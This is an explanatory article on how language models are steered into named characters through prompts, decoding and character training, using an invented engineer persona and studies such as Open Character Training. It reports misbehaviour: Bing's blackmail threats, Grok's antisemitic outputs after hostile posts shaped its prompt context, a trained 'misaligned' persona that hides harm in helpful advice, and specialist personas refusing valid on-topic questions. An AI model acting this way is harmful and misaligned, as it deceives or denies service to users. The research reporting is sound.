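# Steering a Language Model into a Named Character, and Why Users Feel They Control It

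## What does it mean for a language model to play a character?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Many chatbots built on these models speak as a particular character, such as a tutor with a first name, a companion with a life story, or a villain in a game. People steer the model into that character by writing instructions, training it further on chosen traits, or altering its internal activity while it writes. A persona is the character the model speaks as, with its traits, beliefs and goals, and is distinct from the model that produces the words. How well steering works, and whether the people doing it have as much control as they feel they do, depends on how a text predictor plays a character.

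### Predicting text means predicting speakers

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A three-hundred-word reply takes several hundred repetitions of this step. During training on an enormous body of human writing, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model.

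In human writing, what comes next often depends on who is speaking. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives an example from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt describes Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts the two will fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to fall faster, and adds that this is wrong. The model changes Pat's beliefs to fit the description while keeping the physics the same.

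Andreas also built a toy version, based on an imagined encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author whose type was not labelled, then had it write its own. About a third of its articles fitted an A-type author, a third fitted a B-type, and the rest fitted only the third type. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state partway through an article could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to its average value for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time. Although the network as a whole held no view about the statements, it had learned from the text alone to write consistently as an author who did.

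Real models in 2022 did this less consistently. Andreas opens his paper with a GPT-3 sample whose narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. The text doesn't reflect a single coherent author. Andreas therefore claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of a speaker's beliefs and aims, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

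Predicting fiction requires more of a model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving a base model of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David weighs friendship against ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. To predict that continuation, a model needs some working account of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

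### From a transcript to an assistant

A base model continues documents. Given only a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To get an answer, the user has to put the question in a document where an answer is likely to come next, and the obvious choice is a transcript of a helpful person answering questions.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's real question. The model then wrote the assistant's next turn. This made a raw language model behave like an assistant without changing its parameters. None of the sample conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but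 the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, because the transcript had established what sort of character was speaking.

Askell and colleagues point out a weakness in the same trick. If the assistant in a story can book a flight, a model that continues the story may imply that it can too, because that is what the character would say. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and they doubted that imitating existing text would achieve this.

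Providers therefore add post-training, a later phase that turns a base model into an assistant with particular habits and traits. The model trains mostly on dialogues between a user and an assistant. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make replies the provider prefers (helpful, accurate, thoughtful) more probable and harmful or mistaken ones less probable. After post-training, the model plays the helpful character without a 4,600-word introduction. Marks and colleagues call this default persona the Assistant. They use the name only for the character, not for the whole software system that people also call an AI assistant.

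Chat software still formats a conversation as a transcript, with markers for whose turn it is, and the model still writes the Assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting. The model treated the request as a fragment of a programming notebook and wrote the notebook's technical metadata.

Nearly all products that offer a named character start from a post-trained model rather than a raw base model. So does most research that uses models to imitate ordinary people, according to Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They think this is a mistake because it produces stereotyped speakers. The usual way of asking for a character is a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to tell the model who it is and how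 to behave. This also depends on post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. When Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) wanted a base model to act maliciously in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they had to describe, in the third person, a man called Alex who means harm, and then ask what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

Writing a named character for a product therefore means asking a model with a strong default persona to speak as someone else.

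### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, published in February 2026 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a general account of how the default speaker arises. Its formal version begins with pre-training, the first phase, in which the model learns only to predict text. That phase gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what an assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. Each training example makes the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply more likely, and the others less likely. The result is a narrower distribution, which can still be influenced by the text the model is given in use. The best way to predict how the system will behave is to ask what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

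On this account, people can sensibly discuss the Assistant's psychology without attributing one to the network. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares this to discussing Hamlet's motives even though he does not exist.

The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated it. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued for treating a language model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra, which come and go while the simulator stays the same. Andreas made the argument about authors that same year. Shanahan and colleagues adopted janus's vocabulary in 2023 and added a comparison with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer yes-or-no questions consistently, but it has not settled on an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates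 that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

A short description of a character fits many possible people, and the conversation narrows them down. Kang and colleagues point out that a handful of traits never picks out one individual, so two runs from the same description can invent incompatible details. For example, a retired engineer may have two daughters in one run and no children in the next. They do not count this as an error by the model. Anyone who wants the daughters to persist has to add them to the text the model receives.

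Moskvoretskii and colleagues searched the saved training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, for directions in its internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and pushing the post-trained model along those early directions still changed its behaviour in the expected way. This supports the idea that post-training selects among characters that are already available. The evidence covers four traits in a fairly small model, though they found a similar pattern in a second one, Apertus-8B.

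Under the persona selection model, post-training can still teach new skills, and a language model can drop out of character or portray a character badly. The persona selection model does not treat the Assistant as a single person who is identical in every conversation. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains everything a language model does, and they leave open whether anything else drives its behaviour.

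### Conditioning on a description

The idea has a compact form:

$$P(\text{next text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{next text} \mid c, \text{context})$$

The sum runs over the possible characters *c*. Each term is the probability that *c* is speaking, given the context so far, multiplied by the probability that *c* would produce the text in question. Kang and colleagues write this as an integral over hidden states of the speaker. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already used the expression for a different purpose, with a "concept" shared by several examples in place of the character.

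Suppose the speaker can only be the Assistant or a blunt retired ship's engineer, and that before anyone describes a character, their probabilities are 90% and 10%. A creator then adds a description of someone who spent forty years in engine rooms, speaks in short sentences and has no patience with euphemism. If this text is 30 times more likely when the engineer is the speaker than when the Assistant is, the engineer's weight becomes 0.10 × 30 = 3, and the Assistant's stays at 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. The engineer's probability is now 3 / 3.9, or about 77%.

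Suppose a user asks whether an old pump is worth repairing, and the engineer would open with a flat "No" 40% of the time and the Assistant 2% of the time. The description raises the chance of that opening from about 6% (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.40) to about 31%. If the software draws "No", the word joins the context and counts as further evidence. Because the engineer is 20 times more likely to say it, his share rises above 98%.

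The starting probability matters as much as the description. If the Assistant had started at 99%, the same description would have raised the engineer's probability to only about 23%.

All these numbers are invented to illustrate conditioning. Nobody has found a list of characters with percentages inside a network, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything like that exists.

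A real measurement shows a similar pattern. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) took text that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had written in a role, and ran it back through the same model in its default state. Surprisal, which is roughly how improbable the model rated each token, started well above the normal level and fell as the text went on. G. interprets this as the model moving away from the Assistant as evidence builds up. This is a plausible hypothesis, but G. has not traced the circuits that would confirm it.

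Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic about how far a post-trained model can move. They think post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of context, so that only things like the speaker's goals still vary. They compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models on five collections of real conversations. The post-trained versions predicted their own output much better than what people had actually written, while the base versions predicted the two about equally well. This tests how well a model matches ordinary human speakers, not how well it plays one invented character. G.'s results show that a few words can still shift a post-trained model a long way. Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries after being told only to be a librarian or a pirate. When asked in its default state whether it had written them, it gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's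 summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Together, the two studies fit better with a model that strongly favors the Assistant at first than with one that cannot leave it.

The formula's two factors, which *R$^2$A* (2026) calls persona selection and persona realization, also correspond to two ways a character can go wrong. A reply can sound unlike the engineer because the Assistant still has most of the probability, or because the model has selected the engineer but predicts his speech poorly. More description may fix the first problem, but it will help less with the second unless it includes samples of his speech. The two factors describe the model's behaviour, and the network need not contain a separate part for each.

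### Who shapes the character

Three parties affect the result. One is the provider, the company that trains and serves the model. Its training determines how likely the model is to start out as the Assistant and how well it can play other characters. The provider may also add its own instructions to every conversation.

The creator is the person or business that writes a character for the provider's model to play. Creators usually write a character definition, which is a profile with a name, a history, traits and sample dialogue. The product inserts this profile into the model's context.

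The user is the person who talks to the character. Some products let users write custom instructions, which the software adds to each conversation, but ordinary messages also shape the character. Shanahan and colleagues note that a conversation extends or overwrites the opening description, so a user can lead a chatbot into a very different role, deliberately or without noticing. In February 2023, users got threats of blackmail and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had meant to be friendly and polite.

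Providers, creators and users have different tools. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks three methods from least to most effect and effort, starting with prompting, then changing the model's internal activity, then training. It describes prompting as surprisingly effective but unstable. A provider can use all three methods, while creators and users who reach the model through someone else's service can mostly use only text. Someone who writes a companion for private use is both creator and user, but can take on the provider's role only by downloading an open model and running it at home.

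## How do written instructions turn a model into a named character?

The creator of a named character writes only part of the text the model receives. Before the model writes the character's first word, software has usually combined the creator's text with pieces written by others and put them all ahead of the user's message. The model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens, called the context, with markers that show who sent each piece.

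### What the model receives

Suppose a creator builds an app around the retired ship's engineer and names him Len Hobday. A woman who lives on a boat opens the app and asks whether her old water pump is worth repairing. The table shows the text that reaches the model, in a typical order. The entries for Hobday are invented, and the order varies between products.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | What the user usually sees | Hobday's version |
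|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | The provider | Nothing, unless the provider publishes them | Give safety advice when someone may be in danger |
| Character definition | The creator | The name and a short blurb, or more if the creator shares it | A profile of Hobday, who never writes lists |
| Custom instructions | The user | All of it | "Answer in bullet points" |
| Stored memories | Software, from earlier conversations | Often a list of saved entries, but not which ones the software inserts | She lives on a narrowboat |
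| Sample dialogue | The creator | As for the definition | Hobday diagnoses a leaking valve |
| Conversation | The user and the model | All of it | Her question about the pump |

The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the software sends the sequence again each time, with the latest messages added. If the conversation outgrows the model's length limit, the software has to cut or summarize part of the sequence. Creators often put sample dialogue inside the definition, though software can also present it as if it were an earlier part of the chat.

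The boat owner sees little of this. If Hobday asks how the narrowboat is holding up, the question probably comes from a stored memory. If he won't discuss a subject, she can't tell whether the provider or the creator prohibited it.

### Which instruction wins

The boat owner wants bullet points, but Hobday's creator has banned lists. The sequence of tokens alone doesn't determine which instruction the model should follow, so providers train models to rank instructions by who wrote them.

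OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's (here, the creator's), then the user's. Hobday should therefore answer in sentences, because the creator's instruction about lists outranks the user's request for bullet points. If the creator had not mentioned lists, the user would get her bullet points, because the format of a reply is a default that users can change.

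OpenAI sets some rules that neither creators nor users can override. Most are prohibitions, such as the one against helping to cause physical harm. Additional safeguards cover users under 18, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update on how models should handle relationships with teenagers, which matters for companion characters. The other rules are defaults that people can change, some more easily than others. Tone can follow from context, so a gruff profile is enough to make the replies gruff. Truthfulness changes only on an explicit instruction, so a creator who wants Hobday to believe that diesel engines were invented in Hull has to write that down.

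The Model Spec keeps changing. OpenAI (2025) told models to obey developers and users except in categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. A revision on 29 October 2026 added guidance on memory and personalization and dropped most of its detailed style advice, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI describes the document as a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

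Researchers teach models the ranking by training them on conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. To earn the reward, the model in training had to identify and reject the conflicting parts and still help with the rest.

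*IH-Challenge* (2026) makes the conflicts harder. Each task has a high-priority instruction and a small program that checks whether the reply obeyed it, whatever the lower-priority messages contain. An attacking model then writes messages meant to make the model being trained disobey.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses a simpler design. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to wrap the user's message in XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap capital and small letters. The right response is the user's message in tags, and the wrong one is the system prompt with its letters swapped. After training on such pairs, two models were about as good at ordinary tasks as before.

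Models don't all learn these lessons equally well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompt and user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. In one set of trials, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 13% of the time. The conflicts were about formatting, word choice and style, which also make up much of a character definition. Whether Hobday writes in bullet points therefore depends on the creator's choice of model as well as the wording of the ban.

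### Writing the engineer

Here is a short definition for Hobday:

> Len Hobday, 71, spent forty years in ships' engine rooms and retired as chief engineer on a North Sea ferry. He lives in Hull. He speaks in short sentences and has no patience with euphemism.

The boat owner writes that her twenty-year-old water pump has started to whine, and asks if it is worth repairing. The replies that follow are invented. Without the definition, the Assistant might begin, "There are several factors to consider, including the cost of parts and the pump's overall condition." With it, Hobday might answer, "No. Twenty years is a good run. Buy a new one."

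**Trait adjectives.** The creator adds that Hobday is blunt, patient and practical. The reply becomes, "No. The bearings are going. You could change them, but the seal will be next. Buy a new one." Adjectives are quick to write and apply to any subject, so they also affect how Hobday talks about a noisy neighbour. But they don't specify how he should respond when two traits conflict. For example, a blunt man would treat a third question about the same pump differently from a patient man.

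Instructions can set a trait at different levels. If the creator writes "a bit blunt", Hobday might say, "Probably not, at that age. I'd price a new one first." If the creator writes "extremely blunt", he might say, "It's scrap. Stop spending money on it." The stronger setting changes his manner but also removes the useful suggestion to compare prices.

**Sample exchanges.** Next the creator writes two short conversations in which somebody reports a fault and Hobday asks about the sound before giving an opinion. Now he might reply, "Does it whine all the time, or only when it starts?" The creator could describe this habit instead, but examples also show the rhythm of his speech and when he stops talking. Examples can also shape replies on new subjects, as Askell and colleagues' sample conversations did. But the model may copy too much from them. If both samples involve worn bearings, Hobday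 may blame worn bearings for unrelated faults.

**Things he would never say.** Finally, the creator bans "great question", lists, and advice to consult a professional. These bans remove some of the Assistant's most recognizable habits but don't tell the model what to do instead. The last one may also conflict with the provider's rules. If the boat owner mentions that the cabin heater gives her headaches, she needs to know that carbon monoxide may be the cause. Hobday can still sound like himself when he warns her: "Turn it off. Get outside. Then ring for help."

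### Setting traits by degree

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) experimented with graded adjectives for the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. These are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. They assembled 104 adjectives, each marking the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Adding words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave nine levels per trait.

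Each prompt combined a few lines of biography with a first-person list of adjectives. At the seventh level of extraversion, the list described the speaker as "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts. The model answered a 300-item personality questionnaire under each prompt. The researchers presented every item separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

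For eleven of the twelve models, scores closely followed the requested levels, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 means the order matches perfectly). The size of the change varied much more between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical score of Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, changed by 3.67 points between the lowest and highest settings, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model.

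Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. With the other traits also pushed to extremes, Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose only from 2.88 at the lowest setting to 3.52 at the highest. Setting several traits together is closer to what a character's creator needs, since characters have more than one trait.

A questionnaire shows only how a model describes itself, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the larger models write social media posts. Separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. The correlation between the requested level and the rating averaged 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The posts also showed traits associated with a type of person. When the researchers asked Flan-PaLM 540B for extremely low openness, some of its posts expressed conservative politics. The researchers' list of adjectives pairs "socially conservative" with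 low openness, which may partly explain this.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, and other researchers extended the method. *SAC* (2025), for example, replaced the Big Five with sixteen narrower traits of adjustable intensity. But *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) reports Serapio-García's own warning that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then, under the same prompts, behave aggressively in a task.

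Later experiments support his claim. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be agreeable, which sharply raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire. The researchers also gave the models moral dilemmas with no correct answer, then repeated each dilemma along with a user's opposing opinion. Research on people suggests that an agreeable character should switch to the user's view more often, but the instruction had almost no effect on how often the models did.

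Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, then asked whether the questionnaire was the problem. Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict particular actions, with correlations rarely above 0.20. So they also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers predicted behaviour on three of the four tasks about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40. When they were in separate conversations, the link collapsed on the task that tested whether models give in to a user's opinion. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not bring their behaviour into line with those descriptions.

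The social media posts do not contradict this, because adjectives describe a way of talking and a post consists of talk. "Extremely blunt" will probably shorten Hobday's sentences, but it is poor evidence of whether he will stick to his verdict on the pump when the owner objects. A creator who cares about that would do better to write it into the definition ("he does not change his mind because someone is upset") and then test it by arguing with him.

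### Ready-made settings and creation forms

Consumer products let people use these techniques without writing a full prompt. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was investing in custom personalities because no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone. That month it gave ChatGPT users a choice of presets, including Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, alongside the existing box for custom instructions. In December 2025 it added controls that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use up or down. These controls resemble the graded levels in the 2023 experiments, but a user who picks "more" does not see what the product changes in response.

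OpenAI treats custom instructions and memory as product features that fall outside the Model Spec's description of the model. It also describes a model's defaults as powerful. A preset therefore changes the Assistant's manner more than it creates a new character. ChatGPT's Cynic preset, for example, has no home town or former job unless the user or the model invents one.

Character.AI is a service for talking to characters, mostly created by its users. Its creation form asks for a name, a description, a greeting and a longer definition, which can contain sample dialogue. The creator may keep the definition private. The greeting opens the conversation in the character's voice, so the model has an example of how the character speaks before the user types anything.

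How people experience these controls is a separate matter from what the controls change.

### What a short description leaves open

In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive describes writing a 300-word profile of a character from an unfinished story and giving it to several models. The profile mentioned that she was half French, and she began talking about wine and cheese in reply to the first message, which had nothing to do with food. When guive put the whole story into the prompt instead, the character could respond convincingly even to situations far from the plot.

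This is one writer's informal trial, but it fits the account of conditioning given earlier. Hobday's definition doesn't specify whether he was married, what he reads, how he treats someone who is grieving or whether he misses the sea. When a user asks about these things, the model fills in details that usually go with the few facts it has. For a man from Hull with forty years at sea, those may well be strong tea, rugby league and complaints about young people.

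This is less of a problem for famous characters. guive noticed that some Character.AI characters were rather good, even though their sheets were about as short as the failed profile and the models behind them were weaker. That is probably because the models had trained on a lot of writing about Batman, much of it fan fiction, so a short sheet only had to identify him. There is no fan fiction about Hobday, so his creator has to supply the material, and scenes or letters in his voice will probably help more than extra adjectives.

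When instructions for a character leave gaps, a post-trained model may also fill them with the Assistant's correct facts and well-made sentences. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a six-year-old who, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. To a person, "act like a child" implies a limited vocabulary, large gaps in knowledge and a tendency to guess. Dong and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect users to list every such constraint.

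### Turning up the strength of a system prompt

In January 2026, Dong and colleagues proposed a way to make a model follow a description more closely without adding words to the description. They call the setting "system prompt strength", and it uses contrastive decoding.

The network's probabilities for the next token start out as raw scores, called logits, which a function called softmax converts. Dong and colleagues run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the character's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference:

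$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right)$$

Here $z^{\text{sys}}$ stands for the scores under the character's prompt, $z^{\text{def}}$ for those under the default, and $\alpha$ for the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. An equivalent form shows what happens to the probability of each token $x$:

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p_{\text{sys}}(x) \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{sys}}(x)}{p_{\text{def}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

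A token gains if the character's prompt made it likelier and loses if the prompt made it less likely.

In the earlier invented example, the engineer's description raised the chance that a reply would open with a flat "No" from 6% to 31%. If we treat all other openings as a single alternative and set $\alpha$ to 1, "No" gets a weight of 0.31 × (0.31 / 0.06), or about 1.60, and everything else gets 0.69 × (0.69 / 0.94), or about 0.51. The chance of "No" is then 1.60 / 2.11, or about 76%. At $\alpha = 2$ it reaches 96%, which makes the engineer a caricature who opens nearly every answer with "No".

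Dong and colleagues tested the method on five open models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show gains and costs, as percentages:

| Test | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys formatting instructions (strict scoring) | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| As a specialist, refuses off-topic questions | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| As a specialist, accepts on-topic questions | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Correct maths answers when playing a weak student | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
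| Correct maths answers when playing a strong student | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |

In the most striking case, Qwen-2.5-14B played a pupil who struggles with maths. Under ordinary prompting it got 91% of the problems right, almost the same as when it played a good pupil. With the prompt strengthened to $\alpha = 2$, it got 11% right. This shows that a stronger prompt can suppress an ability the model plainly has, but not that the result resembles a struggling pupil, who would make particular mistakes and get the easy questions right.

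The results are less encouraging in the specialist rows, where Llama at the highest setting refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. Dong and colleagues write in one passage that acceptance of on-topic questions stays stable or rises, but their main results show it falling in all five models.

A variant partly fixes this. It replaces the default prompt in the second run with a description of the behaviour to avoid, such as "an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". With that contrast and $\alpha = 2$, Llama accepted 97% of on-topic questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. It still refused fewer than 4% of off-topic questions written to trick it. For Hobday, the creator could describe a version to avoid, who is chatty, hedges everything and likes to use lists. The things Hobday never says would be more useful in that description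 than in his definition.

Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a strength between 0.5 and 1, and going higher only for behaviour that conflicts with being a helpful assistant. The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply. It also needs the model's raw scores for every token, which most people who build characters on someone else's service can't get. It amplifies whatever the description has already changed, so it would presumably amplify the wine and cheese too. A provider can also train the character into the model, and Lambert reports in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that this is more robust than prompting.

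### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 its public character changed abruptly. It called itself "MechaHitler", posted antisemitic remarks and wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator.

xAI afterwards published part of the system prompt it had used, and guive reproduces several lines. One told Grok that it was a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". "Based" is internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects, and is mostly a term of praise on the political right. According to other lines, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. They do sketch a kind of person in very few words, and guive argues that the model filled in the rest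 with the crudest available stereotype of a far-right internet user.

xAI gave its own explanation on 12 July, with an apology. It blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and maintained that the underlying language model was not the cause. For 16 hours, by this account, outdated code had left Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI named the line about offending people as one of those responsible. It also named instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Together these would have let hostile users help write the character, because their posts were part of the context and Grok had orders to match them.

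guive suspects that training played a part. On 21 June, Musk had asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok. To see what such material might do, guive gave a base model, Llama 3.1, the published lines along with sample dialogues based on some of the replies to Musk. The assistant in these dialogues had the name "Grak". The model reproduced Grok's answers about Hitler, about Stancil and about Cindy Steinberg, whose name had featured in the antisemitic posts. A reader objected that "Grak" was an obvious hint. guive changed the name to Elvira, removed a line that mentioned X, and got the same behaviour, though it took more attempts.

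The experiment shows that a few lines of instruction and some ugly examples are enough to produce this character in a different model, but it cannot show what happened inside xAI. The sample dialogues took the place of training that may never have happened, and they could equally represent the hostile posts in xAI's version. Nobody outside the company can rerun the system of 8 July with one component removed. Training and the prompt may both have contributed, since a model that training had already moved towards such a character would have needed less prompting.

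## What does training on a character add to instructions?

Researchers can give an open model the same character through instructions and through training, then compare the results, which nobody outside xAI could do for Grok.

Character training is post-training meant to give a model stable traits, values and manners. Anthropic added it with Claude 3 in 2024. In an interview quoted by Lambert, Anthropic's Amanda Askell said that the model writes questions that bear on a trait, answers them, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Some developers publish specifications of the traits they train towards, but none has published its full procedure.

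*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) was the first complete public version of character training, with code, data and trained models. It trained 11 personas into each of three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Eight of the personas are mostly matters of style, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and sycophantic. The other three are "flourishing", which is candid and puts the good of humanity first; "loving", which is gentle and supportive; and "misaligned", which hides harm in advice that looks helpful. All 11 are temperaments without a life story. The three models had already been through post-training, so each new character had to displace the Assistant.

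### From trait statements to pairs of replies

Each persona starts as a trait specification of about ten handwritten first-person statements. One of the humorous persona's statements begins, "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". For Len Hobday, the retired ship's engineer, a creator might write, "I give my verdict first and explain it only if someone asks."

Maiya and colleagues then wrote several prompts for each statement to bring out the trait, had a larger model extend the list, and added general prompts from an existing collection. Two models answered every prompt. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, had the trait statements in its system prompt, and its private reasoning opened with a sentence the researchers wrote about wanting to express those traits. The student, the model they were going to train, answered with no instructions. The teacher's reply was labelled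 "chosen" and the student's "rejected".

The researchers leave the teacher's system prompt and reasoning out of the training data. A training example for Hobday would contain the boat owner's question about her pump, the chosen reply ("No. Twenty years is a good run. Buy a new one.") and the rejected reply ("There are several factors to consider..."). The student is therefore trained to answer as the teacher does, but without the instructions.

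### The preference objective

An older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to raise the student's scores. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and adjusts the student directly. For each pair, the training algorithm tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

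- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected reply.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole reply under the model in training, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each fraction is therefore the factor by which training has made a reply likelier. Its logarithm is zero if nothing has changed, and negative if the reply has become less likely.
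- $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. Maiya and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The closer the result is to 1, the closer the loss is to zero.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes Hobday's reply 20 times more likely and the Assistant's reply 20 times less likely. The logarithms are about 3 and −3, so the bracket is 6. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.6, $\sigma$ becomes 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.44. A 14-token reply becomes 20 times more likely if the probability of each token rises by only 24%. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

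The loss depends only on how likely Hobday's reply is relative to the Assistant's, so it can fall even while Hobday's reply becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the Assistant's reply drops faster. Maiya and colleagues add a term that counters this by directly raising the probability of the chosen reply. They also add a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities.

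The training used low-rank adapters, which leave the model's large matrices frozen and add to each the product of two much thinner matrices. At the rank used, 64, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains only about 3% as many numbers as the matrix itself, so a character takes little storage and people can attach or detach it.

The pairs are flawed because the two replies differ in both character and source model, and nothing in the loss separates Hobday's bluntness from GLM 4.5 Air's own habits of phrasing. In *Open Character Training*, a post named after the paper, the blogger mo describes running into this problem while replicating the work. When mo tried the older approach, the reward model learned to recognize the teacher's style instead of the character, and the student settled into short, repetitive openings. *Persona Cartography* (2026), which used a modified version of the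 procedure to train the Big Five personality traits, had the teacher write both replies. This made the trained traits less entangled with one another.

### Training on the model's own descriptions

After preference training, the student writes its own material for a second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection. The name describes the kind of text the student writes, and the method does not require the model to have real insight into itself.

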